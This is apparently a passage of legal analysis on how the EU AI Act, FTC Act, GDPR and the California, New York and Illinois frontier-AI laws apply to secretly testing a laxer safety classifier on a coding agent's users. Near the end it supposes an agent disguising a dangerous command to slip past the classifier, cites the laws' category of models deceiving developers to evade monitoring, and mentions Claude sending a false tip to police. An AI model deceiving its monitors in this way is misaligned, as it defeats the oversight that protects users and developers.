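The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in the areas listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 in certain regulated products. It also extended Article 60 to some of those products.

The amendment did not postpone Articles 60 and 61, which are in a different chapter from the delayed rules. They appear to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives for provisions that were neither already in force nor delayed. However, the delayed chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is uncertain how much effect Article 60 has before December 2027.

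### Whether they cover an agent on the market

A general coding or browsing agent is probably not high-risk. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, including what its maker says in the instructions and advertising. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment among the areas that Article 60 covers. Writing software or browsing the web is not in itself one of those areas. But if the maker advertised a browsing agent for screening job applicants, the agent could be high-risk. If a customer adapted a general agent to that purpose, the maker's duties could pass to the customer.

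EU lawmakers expect some agents to be high-risk. The 2026 amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but the list doesn't determine which agents those bodies will have to assess.

Even if an agent is high-risk, an A/B test on its existing customers probably doesn't count as testing under Article 60, which covers testing before a system goes on the market. The Act also defines real-world testing as temporary testing to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements, whereas most A/B tests are meant to show which version does better. The best counterargument is that a much weaker safeguard turns one arm of the test into a new system that is not yet on the market. It is uncertain whether changing a single classifier would be enough.

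Once the main duties apply, a high-risk agent on the market must meet them in every arm of an A/B test, even if Article 60 does not cover the test. These include duties on risk management and human oversight. An arm that fell short of them would be illegal even if users consented to it. An agent already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

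The Act requires consent from people who try an unfinished high-risk product, but not from customers when a company compares two compliant versions of a finished one. That is reasonable when both versions are adequate. But the Act does little to protect customers when the maker of a general agent removes a safeguard, because the high-risk requirements don't apply to that agent.

### Consumer protection and data protection

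In the United States, section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

Both bans apply more readily to secretly removing a safeguard than to comparing two adequate ones. If the company states in its manual that a classifier blocks force pushes by default, that statement is false for users in a test arm without the block. Those users also can't avoid the risk, because they don't know about it. The company could reply that few people were hurt and that everyone benefits from a better classifier. It could also point to a clause stating that features may vary, but such a general clause would probably not excuse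 a specific false statement. It is uncertain how a court would weigh these arguments for an agent's safeguards.

EU consumer law also bans misleading statements and omissions, but it mainly protects people acting outside their work. A developer who uses an agent at work would depend more on their employer's contract with the agent's maker.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company uses data about identifiable people, including when it assigns their accounts to the arms of an A/B test and records the results. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned, and must tell them why it is using their data. If it relies on legitimate interest, they can object. Consent to the use of data is separate from consent to take part in a test.

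The GDPR also requires appropriate security for personal data. If a weaker classifier lets an agent send a customer list to the wrong address, the organisation responsible for the data must normally report the leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These duties protect even people who have never used the agent. The responsible organisation is usually the employer, but the agent's maker may also become responsible if it uses the data for its own experiment.

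### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
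|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three require a public report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A laxer permission classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so it probably doesn't trigger this requirement. Under the California and New York laws, the developer also explains how it decides what counts as a substantial modification.

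An experiment is more likely to conflict with the developer's own safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to follow it, and not to make materially misleading statements about following it. If the framework lists the classifier as a protection against cyberattacks, weakening the classifier for even 1% of users could be a violation. If the framework doesn't mention the classifier, the developer probably has nothing to disclose, so a vague framework leaves more freedom to experiment. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is meant to limit vagueness by requiring the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail".

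The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. All three laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
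- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The loss of a $10 million database would reach only 1% of the property threshold. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police apparently would not qualify either.

Of the four, deception is the most likely to occur in a test of a weaker safeguard. An agent might disguise a dangerous command to get it past the classifier. The laws make an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, but it probably wouldn't apply to an A/B test on customers, which isn't designed for that. The developer would still have to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and two developers could easily disagree.

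New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a company takes 72 days to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with the false tip, the 72 hours start only after those 72 days.

Users would learn little from these reports. California and New York exempt them from public records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. Neither New York nor Illinois lets users sue under its law. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will check whether developers are complying. They may be the first outsiders with a legal right to see how a company's experiments fit its framework.

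### A laxer classifier for 1% of users

Suppose a large US developer gives a random 1% of its coding agent's users a laxer permission classifier for two weeks. It pays for the test itself, sells the agent in the United States and the EU, and tells nobody about the test. If the agent runs a million sessions a day, 140,000 sessions use the laxer classifier. If the change doubles an incident rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions, it causes about 14 extra incidents. Assume that all three state laws are in force.

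| Law | Does it restrict the test? | How certain is this? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | No | Fairly certain | A federal grant pays for the test |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Probably not | Fairly certain for a general agent, less so for a specialised one | The maker sells the agent for hiring, and the laxer version counts as a new system |
| FTC Act | Possibly | Uncertain | The manual accurately describes both versions |
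| GDPR | Yes, the company needs a legal basis and has to explain how it uses people's data | Fairly certain, but whether it needs consent is unclear | The company uses no data about identifiable people |
| State frontier laws | Probably not | Depends on the company's framework | The framework promises the stricter classifier to everyone |

The duty to report depends on what the 14 incidents are. If they are all lost drafts, the company probably doesn't have to report any of them. If one is a leaked list of European customers, the GDPR probably requires somebody to report it within 72 hours, while the state laws require nothing. If an agent deceived the classifier, the state laws might require a report even if no files were lost.

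The company could remove much of the legal risk by describing both versions publicly and inviting volunteers. This would make a charge of deception much harder to prove, and the company could explain how it would use the volunteers' data when they signed up. It would still have to protect other people's data and report leaks.
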